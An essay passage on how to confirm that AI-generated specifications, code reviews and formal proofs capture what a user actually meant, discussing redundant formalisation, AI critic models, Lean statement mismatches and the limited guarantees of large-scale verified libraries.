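If there are no tests, software can have a model formalise the same request several times and compare the results. A disagreement shows that the request has more than one reading, so the system can ask the user which one they meant. Suppose a model chooses one of two readings 90% of the time. The chance that $n$ independent attempts all choose it is $0.9^n$, so three attempts will miss the other reading 73% of the time and ten will miss it 35%.

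As with candidate programs, all the versions can share one misreading. Using several different models would help only if they have different habits.

Software can also check whether a program's code, its specification and an explanation in ordinary language agree. In Clover, a system by Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), a verifier checks the code against the specification. For the other comparisons, a language model recreates one of the three from another, for instance by writing a new specification from the explanation, and the software checks whether the new version is equivalent to the original. On textbook programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones.

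Clover accepted no incorrect examples in its tests, but that result applies to cases where the code, docstring and formal annotations don't fit together. If an AI repeats the same misreading in all three, they will agree with each other and pass every check. Adding the user's original request to the comparison may not help, because the model that checks it may misread it in the same way.

The reverse translation that Alrashed and colleagues used for database queries has a similar weakness. Producing redundant versions is still worthwhile if it takes little computation, but agreement between them is a poor reason to skip asking the user.

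### AI critics

An AI can also look for errors and describe them to a human reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also described bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic described fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

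False alarms matter more as plans get better. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong plans and 20% of correct ones:

| Wrong plans per 1,000 | Justified objections | False alarms | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The critic is equally good in both rows, but a reviewer in the second has to read about 13 objections to find a justified one, and many people would stop reading them.

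It may help to show evidence instead of a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust was better placed. For a database query, the software might similarly show a list of authors that includes Abigail Adams, without the comment "this query is wrong". The user can then see at once whether the query is wrong.

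Critics have particular trouble when a plan breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies such bugs, which rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. But a critic that has to infer the rule can get it wrong or miss it, as the AI reviewers of the interpolation function did.

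No one in these experiments checked a plan for something they wanted themselves. The experiments show that critics can find more errors in code and improve fact-checking, but they don't show how often a critic would help someone notice that a program doesn't do what they meant.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they translate a theorem into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose someone asks whether any number other than 10 satisfies n − 10 = 0. The answer should be no, but if the formal statement uses natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that 3 does.

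Such mismatches are common even in material researchers rely on. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a popular benchmark of competition problems, each stated in both ordinary language and Lean, and found that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems. Some differences were errors, while others made the problem easier.

The wording can also be wrong before anyone formalises it. Paul Erdős posed the problem now numbered 124 in several papers, some of which left out a key condition. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved the version without the condition, and Lean checked the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that this version follows from a known result and is weaker than the problem Erdős presumably meant. The proof is correct, but someone had to know what made the question interesting to notice the missing condition,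 because comparing the formal statement with the printed wording would not have revealed it.

### What 123 verified libraries guarantee

Proofs about software now cover far more code than they did a few years ago. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project, done with the company Theorem, began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

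According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property. For any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee has several bounds:

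| Part of the guarantee | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 239 test programs | Functions that no test program calls |
| Input | Any input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Computer | A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Behaviour that differs from the model |
| Execution | One thread | Errors that arise when several threads interact |
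| Result | A normal exit | Whether the output is the one the user wanted |

This property is valuable for software that reads files from strangers, because attackers often exploit memory errors. But versions of `keep_one_copy` and `drop_repeated` could both satisfy it, and so could a program that ignores its input and exits.

A failed assertion counts as a violation, so a proof guarantees more if the original test contains a useful assertion. For example, if a test of a compression library asserts that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, the proof covers that behaviour too. A proof's guarantees therefore depend on what someone thought to test, often years earlier and for another purpose.

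OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a much stronger claim about behaviour. The proof was possible because engineers had already agreed in detail on what the format should be, and few personal requests come with a document like that.

Someone still has to trust the specification and the model of the computer. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the Signal messaging app's encryption software. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines describing the required properties and the processor's behaviour. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean had checked it against the approved specifications.

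This reduces the amount of text people need to review by a factor of 250. Reviewing 26,000 lines would still take 260 hours at 100 lines an hour, the rate recommended for code review. Specifications may be slower to read than code, and the earlier experiments suggest that reading them is not a reliable way to find their faults. But other projects can reuse the description of the processor, and engineers can test it against real hardware.

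Faults can also lie outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran Lean-verified code 105 million times. The verified code had no memory errors, but the test found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. At least one was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, so better specifications of the program would not have prevented it.

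### What only the user can supply

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the difficulty has moved from proofs to specifications, as Kleppmann expected. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the libraries and libsignal support their view. In one case they discuss, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude formalise a software toolkit and received 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short requests. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't accept that it shows whether the code is correct.

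Software can detect that the common-elements specification permits an empty list and point out that nobody has said how to handle repeated numbers. But it can't tell whether this user wants [2] or [2,2] unless the answer follows from something the user has already said or done.

The user also has to decide which gaps matter. A 64 MB limit may be ample for a program that reads email attachments but too small for one that reads video. Software can report the limit and might even warn that most videos exceed it. But the user may be planning to add video next year and may not have mentioned it.
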